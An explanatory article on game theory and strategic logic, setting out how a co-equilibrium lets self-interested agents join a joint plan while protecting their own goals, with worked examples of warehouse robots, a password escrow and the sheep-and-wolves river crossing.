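# Social contracts among individually rational agents: how a shared goal can bind agents that put their own goals first

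## What is a social contract among agents with goals of their own?

A social contract among agents is a joint plan for reaching a goal that all of them share. Each agent accepts the plan only on stated conditions about its own goal. The agents may be programs, robots or people. Each agent pursues an individual goal, and they all share a societal goal, such as keeping their shared system running and safe. The subject belongs to game theory and to the branch of logic that studies what agents can achieve alone and in groups.

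Suppose delivery robots from rival firms share a warehouse. Each robot has its own parcels to deliver and no stake in anyone else's. Every firm loses if the aisles jam, so the robots have a shared goal of keeping them clear. A traffic plan could achieve this by setting which robots enter which aisle and which give way. But a robot that gives way depends on its rivals to do the same in turn, and if they don't, its parcels may never arrive. When can the robots adopt the shared goal without putting their own goals at risk?

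Enqvist and Goranko (2022) formalize this question in *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*. They suppose that agents enter a "social contract" over a common objective only if pursuing it would not compromise their own objectives. They call a joint plan that meets this condition a co-equilibrium.

### A game played on a graph of states

The smallest version of the warehouse has two robots, Red and Blue, at opposite ends of an aisle too narrow for them to pass each other. Each has a parcel for the far end. In every round each robot picks one of two actions, *go* or *wait*, and both pick at the same moment. A state describes the situation between rounds, and the two actions together determine the next state:

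| Red | Blue | What follows from the start |
|---|---|---|
| go | wait | Red is through |
| wait | go | Blue is through |
| wait | wait | nothing changes |
| go | go | the aisle jams for good |

A robot that gets through drives off, and the other then has the aisle to itself and needs only to go.

This is a concurrent game, played in rounds on a graph whose points are states. In each round all the agents act at once, and each combination of actions leads along one arrow to one next state. In *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* (2023), an overview of the field, the logician Valentin Goranko explains that chance can be modelled as an extra agent called "nature", whose actions settle whatever the others leave open.

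A history records a game's states so far and the actions that led from one to the next, for instance "start; Red goes and Blue waits; Red is through". A strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent does after every possible history. Blue's strategy might be to wait until Red is through and then go. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each agent, and together these determine how the whole game unfolds. If Red's strategy is to go at once, the two strategies form a profile we could call "Red first", in which Red crosses in the first round and Blue in the second, so the aisle never jams.

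An agent deviates when it departs from the strategy that the profile assigns to it. Suppose Blue deviates from "Red first" by going in the first round. The robots meet in the middle, and Red's parcel is stuck even though Red followed the plan. Red can also block Blue by never setting off, because Blue then waits forever.

No plan for this aisle satisfies Enqvist and Goranko's condition, because neither robot has a strategy that guarantees its own delivery. A robot that sets off while its rival is still at the other end risks meeting it coming the other way, and a robot that never does so depends on its rival to cross first. Yet the two robots together could deliver both parcels. If each firm also had a slow corridor of its own, the plan "everyone uses their own corridor" would satisfy the condition, because the aisle would stay clear and no robot could stop another's delivery.

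One reason strategies refer to histories, and not just to the current state, is that an agent may need memory to reach its goal. In an example from Goranko's overview, a single agent keeps returning to a junction and has to visit both the place on its left and the place on its right. If its strategy depends only on the current state, it turns the same way every time and never reaches the other place. Remembering its last turn lets it visit both.

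The second reason, which bears directly on contracts, is that different agents' deviations can lead to the same state, and the right response may depend on who deviated. Enqvist and Goranko construct a three-player game in which player 1 shares one goal with player 2 and another with player 3. If player 3 breaks the plan, player 1 must turn one way to save the goal it shares with player 2, but it must turn the other way if player 2 breaks the plan. Both breaches lead to the same state, so player 1 needs a strategy that depends on the actions taken as well as the states visited. A robot has a similar problem if it can see that a crossing is blocked but has no record of who drove into it.

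That makes observation important. Goranko's overview mostly assumes that agents know the whole game, see everything that happens and can communicate, but warns that these assumptions are sometimes unjustified. Rival firms, for example, may well prefer to hide their robots' routes. If they do, it is harder to work out what an agent can guarantee, and the agent may be able to guarantee less.

### Goals about time

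The goal "the aisle never jams" describes an entire game, which goes on forever in these models. Logicians write such goals with a few temporal operators. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any statements that are true or false at a state, *r* means "Red's parcel has arrived", and *jam* means "the aisle has jammed".

| Symbol | Reading | True of a course of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
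| X φ | next | φ holds at s₁ | X *r*: Red delivers in the first round |
| G φ | always | φ holds at every state | G ¬*jam*: the aisle never jams |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at some state | F *r*: Red delivers sooner or later |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some state, and φ at every state before it | ¬*jam* U *r*: Red delivers, and no jam comes first |

The sign ¬ means "not". In the aisle, the societal goal is G ¬*jam*, Red's individual goal is F *r*, and Blue's is F *b*, where *b* means that Blue's parcel arrives. If both robots follow "Red first", all three goals are met.

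The choice of operator matters because F *r* sets no deadline, so a robot that delivers after a million rounds has fully met its goal. A firm that needs the parcel by noon has a different goal, such as ¬*noon* U *r*, and a plan that protects the first goal may not protect the second.

Goals of this sort either hold or fail. The word "goal" also implies less here than in ordinary speech. In Goranko's overview, a goal is a set of states or of courses of the game, and calling an agent rational means only that it acts to bring about the goal assigned to it. These definitions don't imply that the agent has beliefs or intentions, so they can cover both a person and a warehouse robot.

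### Nash equilibrium and security level

Other goals come in degrees, and game theory represents them with numbers, or payoffs. The standard example of a clash between individual and shared interest is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version without prisoners. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hand over the cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). If a player's own cap is worth 1 to that player and the other's cap is worth 2, these are the payoffs, Bill's first:

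| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bill does better by keeping his cap, whatever Rose does. If she hands hers over, he gets 3 instead of 2, and if she doesn't, he gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for Rose. But if both reason this way and keep their caps, they get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each by exchanging them.

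A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no agent gains by deviating alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. In every other outcome, at least one player is cooperating and would gain by defecting, going from 2 to 3 if the other player cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the other defects.

An agent's security level is the best payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Bill's worst result is 0 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, so his security level is 1. In any game, an agent at a Nash equilibrium receives at least its security level, since otherwise it could gain by switching to the strategy that guarantees that level. In this game, Bill's equilibrium payoff equals his security level.

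Goals that are either met or not met fit the same scheme, with a payoff of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the narrow aisle, Red and Blue each have a security level of 0, but each would have 1 with a private corridor.

### Two senses of "individually rational"

Writers on this subject use "individually rational" to describe both agents and contracts, but with different meanings. An individually rational *agent* puts its own goal first, while an individually rational *contract* leaves no agent worse off than it would be without the contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract between Bill and Rose to exchange caps is individually rational because each gets 2 if both keep it and can expect only 1 without it. But if Bill and Rose are individually rational agents and nothing binds them to the contract, each will do better by breaking it.

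Comparing payoffs with and without a contract therefore shows very little about whether joining is safe, because the comparison assumes that everyone will comply. Enqvist and Goranko set a stricter requirement that an agent's own goal must remain protected even if the other agents don't comply. The cap exchange falls well short of this requirement, since a player who keeps the agreement can end up with nothing.

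Enqvist and Goranko assume that agents are "first of all individually rational and only then collectively rational". We can call an agent *collectively minded* if it serves the societal goal whenever doing so does not compromise its own goal. For example, a robot that has made its last delivery has already secured its own goal, which gives it no reason to park in a bay rather than across an aisle. A collectively minded robot would still choose the bay, but it would not give up a delivery to keep the aisle clear.

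This is a modest assumption, but the idea of a contract depends on it. If agents cared only about their own goals, a plan could protect every one of those goals and still give no agent a reason to carry out the shared part.

### Where the idea comes from

Around 2000, Marc Pauly's coalition logic and the alternating-time temporal logic of Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman let researchers state precisely what a group of agents can guarantee whatever everyone else does. Both logics treat agents outside the group as adversaries or as a randomly behaving environment, but most agents that share a warehouse or a society are neither enemies nor full allies.

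In *Socially Friendly and Group Protecting Coalition Logics* (2018), Goranko and Enqvist set out to describe the middle ground and named two aims. The first, social friendliness, means that agents reach their own goals while leaving room for others to reach theirs. Their example is a family with limited savings, in which Ann wants a new kitchen, Bill a car and their son Charlie a trip to Disneyland. If Ann settles for a cheap kitchen, enough remains for a cheap car and a cheap trip, or for an expensive version of either. If she insists on a designer kitchen, the others can no longer have both a mid-priced car and a trip. A socially friendly choice secures Ann's goal and keeps the others' goals possible, but it does not guarantee that they will reach them. A later paper, *Inquisitive Action Logic* (2026), presents a logic that can express the same statements about agents' powers, though translating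 them into the 2018 logic can make them exponentially longer.

The second aim, group protection, is for agents to cooperate while protecting their own goals, and this is the aim that leads to the social contract. For example, Alice and Bob each keep data on a server and would like access to the other's, but neither wants to give access without getting it. If they send each other passwords simultaneously and the game ends there, an honest sender has no protection against a false password. Goranko and Enqvist add a second round in which each player may accept the result or change their own password, which makes the one already sent useless. They conclude that a safe exchange is then possible.

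The game as they describe it still has a gap. Bob can send his true password, then change it in the second round at the same moment that Alice accepts. He can then access her data, but she cannot access his. The version in Goranko's 2023 overview closes the gap. Players first check the password they received, and may change their own only if the one they received is false. This small change in the rules makes cooperation safe, because Bob can no longer back out after an honest exchange and Alice can still cancel if he cheats.

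The 2018 paper deals only with the immediate outcome of a joint action. The 2022 paper adds temporal operators, so that goals can concern the whole future, and introduces the social contract and the co-equilibrium. *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments* (Goranko 2024), a summer school lecture, still addresses the problem of how agents can work towards societal goals while guarding their own interests against "possible defaults and betrayals by the others".

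The term "social contract" comes from political philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, theories in that tradition try to show that the members of a society have reason to endorse and comply with its basic rules, and the agreement itself justifies the rules. The parties agree for their own reasons, which need not be impartial or moral. Enqvist and Goranko keep the idea of voluntary acceptance, with each party judging the plan by its own goal, but they offer no theory of legitimacy. Their contract consists of a strategy for each agent. It sets up no ruler to punish those who break it, so any protection an agent has must come from its own strategy.

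## What does a co-equilibrium promise that a Nash equilibrium does not?

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by leaving the plan while the others keep to it. In a co-equilibrium, an agent that keeps to the plan reaches its own goal even if all the others leave it. Enqvist and Goranko introduced the co-equilibrium because they doubt that Nash equilibrium is much use for goals that agents either meet or miss, and their objection concerns the agents that miss.

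### An agent with nothing left to lose

Suppose the robots Red and Blue arrive together at a goods lift that will make one more trip today. The lift carries one robot. If both board, it breaks down and neither gets upstairs. Each robot's goal is to reach the upper floor, and the societal goal is to keep the lift working. With 1 for success and 0 for failure, these are the payoffs, Red's first:

| | Blue boards | Blue waits |
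|---|---|---|
| **Red boards** | 0, 0 (lift breaks) | 1, 0 |
| **Red waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Under the plan "Red boards and Blue waits", Red succeeds and cannot do better. Blue gets 0, and would also get 0 by boarding alongside Red. Neither robot can gain by deviating alone, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium, and it keeps the lift working.

But the others cannot deter Blue from breaking the plan. Losing is the worst outcome for an agent with a goal of this kind, and Blue already loses by following the plan, so, as Enqvist and Goranko argue, no punishment can leave it worse off. Blue even has a slight reason to break the plan, because boarding would get it upstairs if Red failed to turn up, and waiting never will. If Red does turn up, Red's delivery fails and the lift breaks, but Blue is no worse off than if it had waited.

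The plan in which both robots board is worse, but it is also a Nash equilibrium, because each robot gets 0 and neither can improve on that by waiting. Of the four plans in the table, only the one in which both wait is not a Nash equilibrium, since either robot could then do better by taking the empty lift.

The result changes if payoffs come in degrees. Suppose each firm has to pay 1 towards the repair. Both robots now get −1 if both board, so Blue has a reason to stay off when Red boards, and the plan that breaks the lift is no longer an equilibrium. Enqvist and Goranko have this contrast in mind. An agent whose goal comes in degrees usually has something left to lose, and the threat of losing it can deter the agent from deviating.

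The objection applies only to equilibria with losers, so it does not affect "Red first", the plan for the narrow aisle, in which both robots deliver. It is also in slight tension with the assumption that agents are collectively minded. If Blue is certain that Red will board, waiting does not reduce Blue's chance of achieving its own goal, and a collectively minded robot would wait for the sake of the lift. The objection applies fully to an agent that cares only about its own goal, or that sees some chance of Red not turning up.

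### Why researchers still use Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium remains the standard tool for checking systems of self-interested programs. Brice's doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), treats it as the most fundamental notion of equilibrium, though not the only one. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) examines how hard it is to check whether a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium when each agent wants to reach a particular state, a goal that is either met or missed. Its systems involve chance, however, which weakens the objection, because an agent with a 30 per cent chance of reaching its state could still lose that chance.

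A designer can also choose which Nash equilibria to accept. Much of Brice's thesis concerns the "constrained existence problem", the problem of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each agent a payoff within a range fixed in advance. Requiring a payoff of exactly 1 for every agent leaves only equilibria without losers. The lift game has no such equilibrium, because the lift takes only one robot.

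Rational verification checks whether one agent's given strategy secures some property against every rational response by the others. Responses are rational if they form a Nash equilibrium or a stricter kind of equilibrium. Rational verification therefore uses what is known about the other agents' goals, which a co-equilibrium does not take into account.

An example of Brice's shows how much that knowledge can matter. Adélaïde and then Barthélémy get the chance to sign a document. Both earn money if both sign, and otherwise they earn nothing. "Neither ever signs" is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by being the only one to sign. But under this plan, Barthélémy would refuse to sign even after Adélaïde had signed, when signing would earn him money. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such plans by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history.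 In this game, that leaves only the plan in which both sign.

If each signer's individual goal is to earn the money, this game has no co-equilibrium, because neither signer can make the other sign. The subgame-perfect equilibrium is more useful for predicting what two self-interested people will do, but the lack of a co-equilibrium is more useful to know for someone who has to be safe against a partner who may be faulty, spiteful or paid by a rival.

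Brice also proposes a stricter notion for protocols among agents that don't trust one another. In a *strong secure equilibrium*, no group of agents can harm an outsider without also harming at least one of its own members. "Red boards and Blue waits" fails this test, since Blue can ruin Red's delivery without harming itself. A strong secure equilibrium comes closer to what Enqvist and Goranko want, but it still protects agents by deterrence. An agent willing to hurt itself can still hurt others, whereas in a co-equilibrium no deviation can stop a follower from reaching its goal.

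In a 2024 lecture, Goranko said that Nash equilibrium suits goals that come in degrees, while co-equilibrium suits win-or-lose goals and is "too strong for quantitative ones". Enqvist and Goranko (2021) had already made the same distinction in *The temporal logic of goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*.

Bill and Rose's exchange of caps shows why this condition is too strong. With payoffs, the natural version is that a follower receives at least a promised amount whatever the others do. On those terms, no plan can promise an agent more than its security level. Bill's security level is 1, which he gets by keeping his own cap, so a co-equilibrium could promise him at most 1, even though the reason to exchange caps was to get 2.

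### A goal for every group

Enqvist and Goranko's exact definition of the co-equilibrium uses a *goal assignment* γ, which gives a goal to every group of agents. A group can be a single agent, all the agents together or anything in between. The notation *C* ▷ θ means that group *C* has the goal θ. With *n* agents there are 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one. Most of them have no significant goal, so the assignment gives them a trivial one that always holds.

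The operator ⟨[γ]⟩ turns a goal assignment into a statement about what the agents can achieve. It is true at a state *s* if there is a strategy profile Σ with the following property:

> For every group *C*, the goal γ(*C*) holds on every course of the game from *s* in which the members of *C* follow Σ, whatever the agents outside *C* do.

In symbols, with Agt for the set of all agents and Plays(*s*, Σ, *C*) for the courses that remain possible when the members of *C* follow Σ:

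> *s* ⊨ ⟨[γ]⟩ if and only if there is a Σ such that, for all *C* ⊆ Agt and all π ∈ Plays(*s*, Σ, *C*), π ⊨ γ(*C*).

The sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true of the state or course on its left. If *C* contains all the agents, only one course is possible, because a full strategy profile fixes how the game unfolds. In a smaller group, the members' strategies have to work against a wider range of behaviour by outsiders.

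A co-equilibrium must be a single strategy profile that works for all the groups. An agent may belong to many groups, but it can follow only one strategy, so being able to achieve each group's goal separately isn't enough. *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* gives the example of an agent called Yin, which can keep a system in safe states forever and can also eventually reach its goal. Yin may still be unable to keep the system safe until it reaches the goal, because the two strategies may be incompatible.

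A co-equilibrium is the case in which only single agents and the group of all agents have goals that matter. Let θ be the societal goal and φₐ the individual goal of agent *a*. A strategy profile Σ is a co-equilibrium at state *s* if it meets two conditions:

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| If all agents follow the plan, they achieve the societal goal. | π ⊨ θ for the one π in Plays(*s*, Σ, Agt) |
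| Any agent that follows the plan achieves its own goal, even if all the others deviate. | π ⊨ φₐ for every agent *a* and every π in Plays(*s*, Σ, {*a*}) |

With agents numbered from 1 to *n*, the statement that a co-equilibrium exists is a single formula:

> ⟨[Agt ▷ θ; 1 ▷ φ₁; …; *n* ▷ φₙ]⟩

The condition on individual goals covers anything the other agents could do, including coordinated attacks and moves that ruin their own chances. The societal goal has no such protection. For example, three robots might each have a slow corridor of their own and plan to use it. If two of them enter the narrow aisle instead and meet there, the aisle jams, but the third still delivers its parcel.

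Goranko's overview expresses the existence of a co-equilibrium with a shorter formula that includes only the individual goals. Read literally, that formula is also true of agents that can all protect themselves but cannot reach any shared goal. The 2022 definition includes the societal goal, which a social contract requires.

### The password exchange

Alice and Bob each want access to the other's data, and their password exchange shows what each part of the definition contributes. Let H_A mean that Alice has access to Bob's data, and H_B that Bob has access to Alice's. The four possible states are that neither has access, only Alice does, only Bob does, or both do.

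Suppose that in each round each of them either sends the true password or withholds it, and that sending a false one counts as withholding. Suppose also that access lasts once someone has it. From the state "neither", the game continues like this:

| Alice | Bob | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| withholds | withholds | neither |
| sends | withholds | only Bob |
| withholds | sends | only Alice |
| sends | sends | both |

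In the state "only Bob", Bob can either send his password, which brings about "both", or keep it to himself. In "only Alice", Alice has the same choice with her password.

Enqvist and Goranko begin with the bare common goal that both eventually have access:

> ⟨[{A, B} ▷ F(H_A ∧ H_B)]⟩

The sign ∧ means "and". This formula is true at "neither", since both could send at once. But it would be just as true if the only way to get there were for Alice to send in the first round and Bob in the next. The game would then pass through "only Bob", where Bob already has what he wanted and could stop. So they tighten the goal:

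> ⟨[{A, B} ▷ (H_A ↔ H_B) U (H_A ∧ H_B)]⟩

The sign ↔ means "if and only if", so now the two must have equal access at every point until both have it. In this game, that forces them to send in the same round. The formula is still too weak, because it states a joint goal and concerns only what happens when both follow the plan. If Alice sends and Bob withholds, the game moves to "only Bob", the worst state for Alice, but the formula remains true.

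The repair is to give each of them an individual goal as well:

> ⟨[{A, B} ▷ F(H_A ∧ H_B); A ▷ G(H_B → H_A); B ▷ G(H_A → H_B)]⟩

Alice's goal, G(H_B → H_A), where → means "if … then", is that at every state, if Bob has access, so does she. This excludes just one of the four states, "only Bob". Bob's goal is the same with the names swapped, so it excludes "only Alice". If both follow the plan, both individual goals hold and neither one-sided state can occur on the way, so the common goal can go back to its simple form.

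If the players can only send passwords directly, no plan makes this formula true at "neither". Suppose Alice's strategy has her send her password at some point while neither has access. Bob could withhold his in that round, and the game would move to "only Bob". To secure her own goal, Alice must therefore never send from "neither", and the same is true of Bob. But then the game stays at "neither" forever and they miss the common goal.

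The argument doesn't depend on the number of rounds, and taking turns wouldn't help either. Whoever sends first gives the other access straight away.

If we add an escrow, a service that holds what two parties hand over until both have delivered, each player can deposit a password with it instead of sending one directly. The escrow checks the passwords, prevents anyone from changing them once deposited, and releases both together once it has two that work. The plan is for both players to deposit in the first round and never send a password directly.

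If Alice and Bob both follow the plan, the game goes from "neither" to "both", which is the common goal. If Alice follows it and Bob doesn't, there are three possibilities. If Bob never deposits a true password, he never gets access to her data. If he deposits it late, both get access together. If he sends it directly to Alice, she gets access and is not harmed. None of these leads to "only Bob", so Alice's goal is secure. Bob's goal is secure for the same reasons, so the plan is a co-equilibrium.

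The check-and-confirm round in Goranko's overview serves the same purpose in a different way. Goranko adds that such deals are now arranged through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions hold.

The guarantee depends on the escrow being part of the rules of the game. If its operator could pass Alice's password to Bob, the operator would be a third agent, and Alice's strategy would have to protect her against both of them. It couldn't, because she would already have handed over her password.

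The escrow can produce a co-equilibrium partly because Alice's individual goal is only to avoid being cheated, which she can ensure alone. If her individual goal were F H_A, to get access to Bob's data, no escrow could produce one, because Bob could always decline to take part. Whether a contract is possible therefore depends a good deal on whether we describe an agent's own goal as avoiding a loss or as getting something from the others.

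### Sheep and wolves

The other example, adapted from a children's puzzle, is about protecting a group. Three sheep and three wolves want to cross a river. Their boat carries one or two animals and has no boatman, so one of the animals has to bring it back for the others. If the wolves on a bank outnumber the sheep there, they eat the sheep. All six animals can cross safely in eleven trips, provided they all stick to the plan.

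In Enqvist and Goranko's version, each animal on the boat's side chooses in every round whether to board or stay. If more than two board, the boat doesn't move. Let *c* mean that all the animals have crossed and *e* that wolves have eaten a sheep. The question is whether this formula is true at the start:

> ⟨[Sheep ∪ Wolves ▷ F *c*; Sheep ▷ G ¬*e*]⟩

The symbol ∪ joins the two groups into one. The common goal is to get everyone across, and the sheep's goal is that no sheep ever gets eaten, whatever the wolves do.

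Strictly speaking, a plan that achieves this isn't a co-equilibrium, because it protects a group of three sheep. No sheep could secure the goal by itself. If one sheep took the boat alone in the first round, it would leave two sheep with three wolves on the near bank. If a second sheep went along, one sheep would be left with the three wolves. Each sheep relies on the other two to follow the plan, and only the wolves count as possible deviators.

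Enqvist and Goranko say that no safe plan exists if all the animals choose at the same time. In their example, the plan begins with a sheep and a wolf crossing together. If the wolf stays behind, two sheep are left with three wolves on the near bank. Sending two wolves first would avoid this danger, but every successful plan has a similar one, which Enqvist and Goranko leave the reader to check.

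This is because the safety rule leaves very few ways through the middle of the puzzle. When there are sheep on both banks, wolves may not outnumber sheep on either one. Since there are three of each animal in total, each bank must then have equal numbers of sheep and wolves. The near bank can first run out of sheep only when it has two sheep, two wolves and the boat, and both sheep leave. While the near bank still has sheep, that position can be reached only if one sheep and one wolf come back together from the far bank.

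Just before that return trip, one sheep and one wolf are on the near bank, and two sheep, two wolves and the boat are on the far bank. The sheep have three options:

| Sheep that board on the far bank | What the wolves there can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | one wolf boards | two wolves face one sheep on the near bank |
| one | neither wolf boards | two wolves face one sheep on the far bank |
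| two | nothing that harms the sheep | the two sheep go back, or the boat is overloaded and stays |

The crossing succeeds only if exactly one sheep boards, but that is fatal if the wolf due to join it stays behind. Sending two sheep keeps the sheep safe but only undoes the previous trip. So if everyone moves at once, the sheep can't both protect themselves and take part in a plan that gets everyone across.

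In another version of the game, all the wolves choose first in each round, and the sheep choose after seeing what the wolves did. In the same position as before, the sheep can now stay safe whatever the wolves do. If one wolf boards, as planned, one sheep joins it. If neither wolf boards, the sheep stay ashore too and nothing changes. If both wolves board, a sheep also boards, which overloads the boat, so it can't leave under the rules. In every other safe position, the sheep can also stay safe by staying put, joining a wolf in the boat or overloading it. The formula is therefore true in this version of the game.

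The wolves have to choose first, so that the sheep can see a deviation before committing themselves. If the sheep chose first, a wolf could watch a sheep get into the boat and then stay ashore, and the sheep would be no safer than when everyone moves at once. Taking turns doesn't help Alice and Bob when they send passwords directly, because whoever sends first has already given away their password.

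The wolves can still prevent the crossing by never boarding, which leaves the common goal unmet and the sheep uneaten. The exact wording of the sheep's goal therefore matters. Goranko's 2024 lecture slides give it as (¬*e*) U *c*, which requires that no sheep gets eaten before everyone has crossed *and* that everyone does cross. The sheep can't guarantee that even if the wolves choose first, since the wolves can stay where they are. The 2022 paper's goal, G ¬*e*, requires only that no sheep is ever eaten, which the sheep can secure.

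### How the two kinds of equilibrium are related

Every co-equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium for the individual goals. If each follower reaches its goal whatever the others do, then all agents reach their goals when everyone follows. Each then has a payoff of 1, the highest possible, so no agent can gain by deviating, whether alone or as part of a group.

Three plans for the password exchange show that the converse fails. The individual goals here are the protective goals, G(H_B → H_A) for Alice and G(H_A → H_B) for Bob.

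| Plan | Both get access | Nash equilibrium | Protects each follower | Co-equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ever sends | no | yes | yes | no |
| Both send directly at once | yes | yes | no | no |
| Both deposit with the escrow | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All three are Nash equilibria, because in each, Alice and Bob both meet their individual goals if they follow the plan. The direct exchange achieves the common goal and has no losers, so the objection about agents with nothing left to lose doesn't apply. Yet Bob can withhold his password and still meet his own goal, in which case Alice misses hers.

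Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a co-equilibrium protects Alice if Bob breaks the agreement, so she can keep her side without first working out what he wants or whether he is competent to pursue it. It doesn't by itself give Bob a stronger reason to keep his side. With an escrow, for example, he could decline to deposit and his individual goal would still be safe.

Enqvist and Goranko's operator can express both kinds of equilibrium, and writing them side by side brings out the contrast. In the lift game, let *r* mean that Red is upstairs and *b* that Blue is. The statement that there is a Nash equilibrium in which Red succeeds and Blue fails is:

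> ⟨[{Red, Blue} ▷ X(*r* ∧ ¬*b*); Red ▷ X ¬*b*]⟩

Red's strategy has to ensure that Blue fails, since otherwise Blue could gain by deviating, but it doesn't have to ensure that Red succeeds. A co-equilibrium would require Red ▷ X *r* instead, and Red has no strategy that guarantees this, because Blue can always board too.

In a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, the strategies of all the other agents together keep each loser from winning. Stating that a Nash equilibrium exists requires a separate case for every possible set of winners, and the number of cases doubles with each additional agent. A single use of the operator is enough to state that a co-equilibrium exists.

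The protective part of a co-equilibrium closely resembles an earlier notion, *t*-immunity. A strategy profile is *t-immune* if deviations by up to *t* agents never make an agent that follows it worse off, so smaller values of *t* give weaker guarantees. In a footnote, Enqvist and Goranko describe the co-equilibrium, when applied to goals that may come in degrees, as "essentially equivalent" to immunity against *n* − 1 deviators, meaning all the other agents at once.

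The word "essentially" is needed because immunity differs from a co-equilibrium in two ways. Immunity does not require the plan to meet a societal goal. It also guarantees an agent only what it would have had if everyone had followed the plan, which may be nothing. When both robots board the lift, each gets 0, and neither can make the other worse off by deviating. That plan is immune to *n* − 1 deviators and is a Nash equilibrium, but it breaks the lift and leaves both parcels downstairs. To guarantee what a co-equilibrium does, an immune plan must also meet every individual goal and the societal goal when all the agents follow it.

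## When can such a contract exist?

A co-equilibrium protects each follower against all the other agents at once. An agent can't count on anyone's help, so it needs a strategy that secures its own goal whatever the others do. Call such a strategy *safe*. The two conditions in the definition of a co-equilibrium then amount to this:

A co-equilibrium exists if and only if we can choose a safe strategy for each agent so that the strategies together achieve the societal goal.

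A contract can exist only if every agent has a safe strategy, however much everyone wants the societal goal. This condition follows from the definition, as do the others derived below. The narrow aisle has no contract because at least one agent there lacks a safe strategy. Even if every agent has one, a contract may not exist, because the safe strategies together may not achieve the societal goal.

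### Combining safe strategies

Safe strategies of different agents never get in each other's way. Suppose Red has a strategy that delivers its parcel whatever Blue does. One thing Blue might do is follow a safe strategy of its own, so Red's guarantee covers that case too, and the same goes for Blue's. In the logic of Enqvist and Goranko this is an axiom called Merge. For single agents numbered from 1 to *n* it reads:

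> ⟨[1 ▷ φ₁]⟩ ∧ … ∧ ⟨[*n* ▷ φₙ]⟩ → ⟨[1 ▷ φ₁; …; *n* ▷ φₙ]⟩

If each agent can secure its goal separately, there is a single strategy profile that secures all the goals. This principle, called Merge, also holds for groups, as long as no agent belongs to two of them. It extends superadditivity, an older principle of coalition logic by which two groups with no common members can together achieve both their goals.

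The principle also holds for long-term goals. Yin's strategies for keeping a system safe and for reaching a goal could clash because one agent had to follow both. But *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* points out that if one agent can keep the system safe and another can reach the goal, together they can keep it safe until they reach the goal. Neither strategy blocks the other, because each agent chooses its own actions.

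Merge doesn't guarantee that the societal goal can be achieved, because the group of all agents overlaps with every single agent. The same strategies have to achieve the societal goal and protect the individual goals. This is easy if, for example, each of three firms wants its own aisle clear and the societal goal is that all three aisles are clear, since any safe strategies will do. It is also easy if one agent has a single strategy that secures both its own goal and the societal goal, because the others can then follow any safe strategies they have. Otherwise we have to search the combinations of strategies for one that meets all the goals.

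### A test for games of one round

In a game of one round, a strategy is just an action, and for small games we can do the search by hand:

1. For each agent, list the actions that secure its individual goal against every combination of the others' actions.
2. If any agent's list is empty, no contract exists.
3. Otherwise, go through the combinations of listed actions. A contract exists if at least one of them achieves the societal goal.

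In step 1 we have to count all the actions the others could take, including those that are unsafe for them.

In the example of Bill and Rose's caps, no contract exists if each player's individual goal is a payoff of at least 1 and the societal goal is a total payoff of 4, which they reach only by exchanging caps. A player who cooperates gets 2 or 0, depending on what the other does, and one who defects gets 3 or 1. Only defection guarantees a payoff of at least 1, so both players must defect, which gives a total of only 2.

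Whether the exchange passes the test depends on how much protection the players want. If each player's goal is a payoff of at least 0, both actions are safe and the exchange passes, but the contract gives the players no protection. If the goal is above 0 and up to 1, only defection is safe, and if it is above 1, neither action is safe.

*Dependencies between players in Boolean games* (Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and Lang, 2007) studies one-round games in which every goal is either met or missed. In one of its examples, three friends are invited to a party. The first wants to go. The second wants to go if the first goes, and to stay at home otherwise. The third wants to go with the second but without the first.

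Only the first friend has a safe action, which is to go. The second can't be sure of matching the first's choice, because they choose at the same time, and the third needs the cooperation of both the others. So no contract exists for any societal goal, not even "somebody goes to the party", which the first friend could bring about alone. The game has two Nash equilibria. In both, the first two friends go, and the third doesn't achieve their own goal, whether the third goes or not.

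Bonzon and colleagues also draw a graph of who depends on whom, with an arrow from one player to another if the second player's choices can affect the first player's goal. They warn that an arrow doesn't always mean a player needs help. If player 1's goal is "*a* or *b*", and player 1 controls *a* while player 2 controls *b*, there is an arrow from 1 to 2, but player 1 can achieve the goal alone by making *a* true. So other agents' influence over an agent's goal rules out a contract only if it leaves that agent without a safe action.

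### Repeating the game

Playing ten rounds instead of one doesn't help Bill and Rose if both use safe strategies, even if each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose the payoffs stay the same and each wants to be sure of an average of at least 1, or 10 points in all. If Bill cooperates in the first round and Rose defects in all ten, he gets 0 in the first round and at most 1 in each of the other nine, so he can't reach 10. A safe strategy must therefore start with defection, and this applies to Rose too. Once both have defected, they face the same problem with nine rounds left, so any two safe strategies lead both players to defect in all ten rounds.

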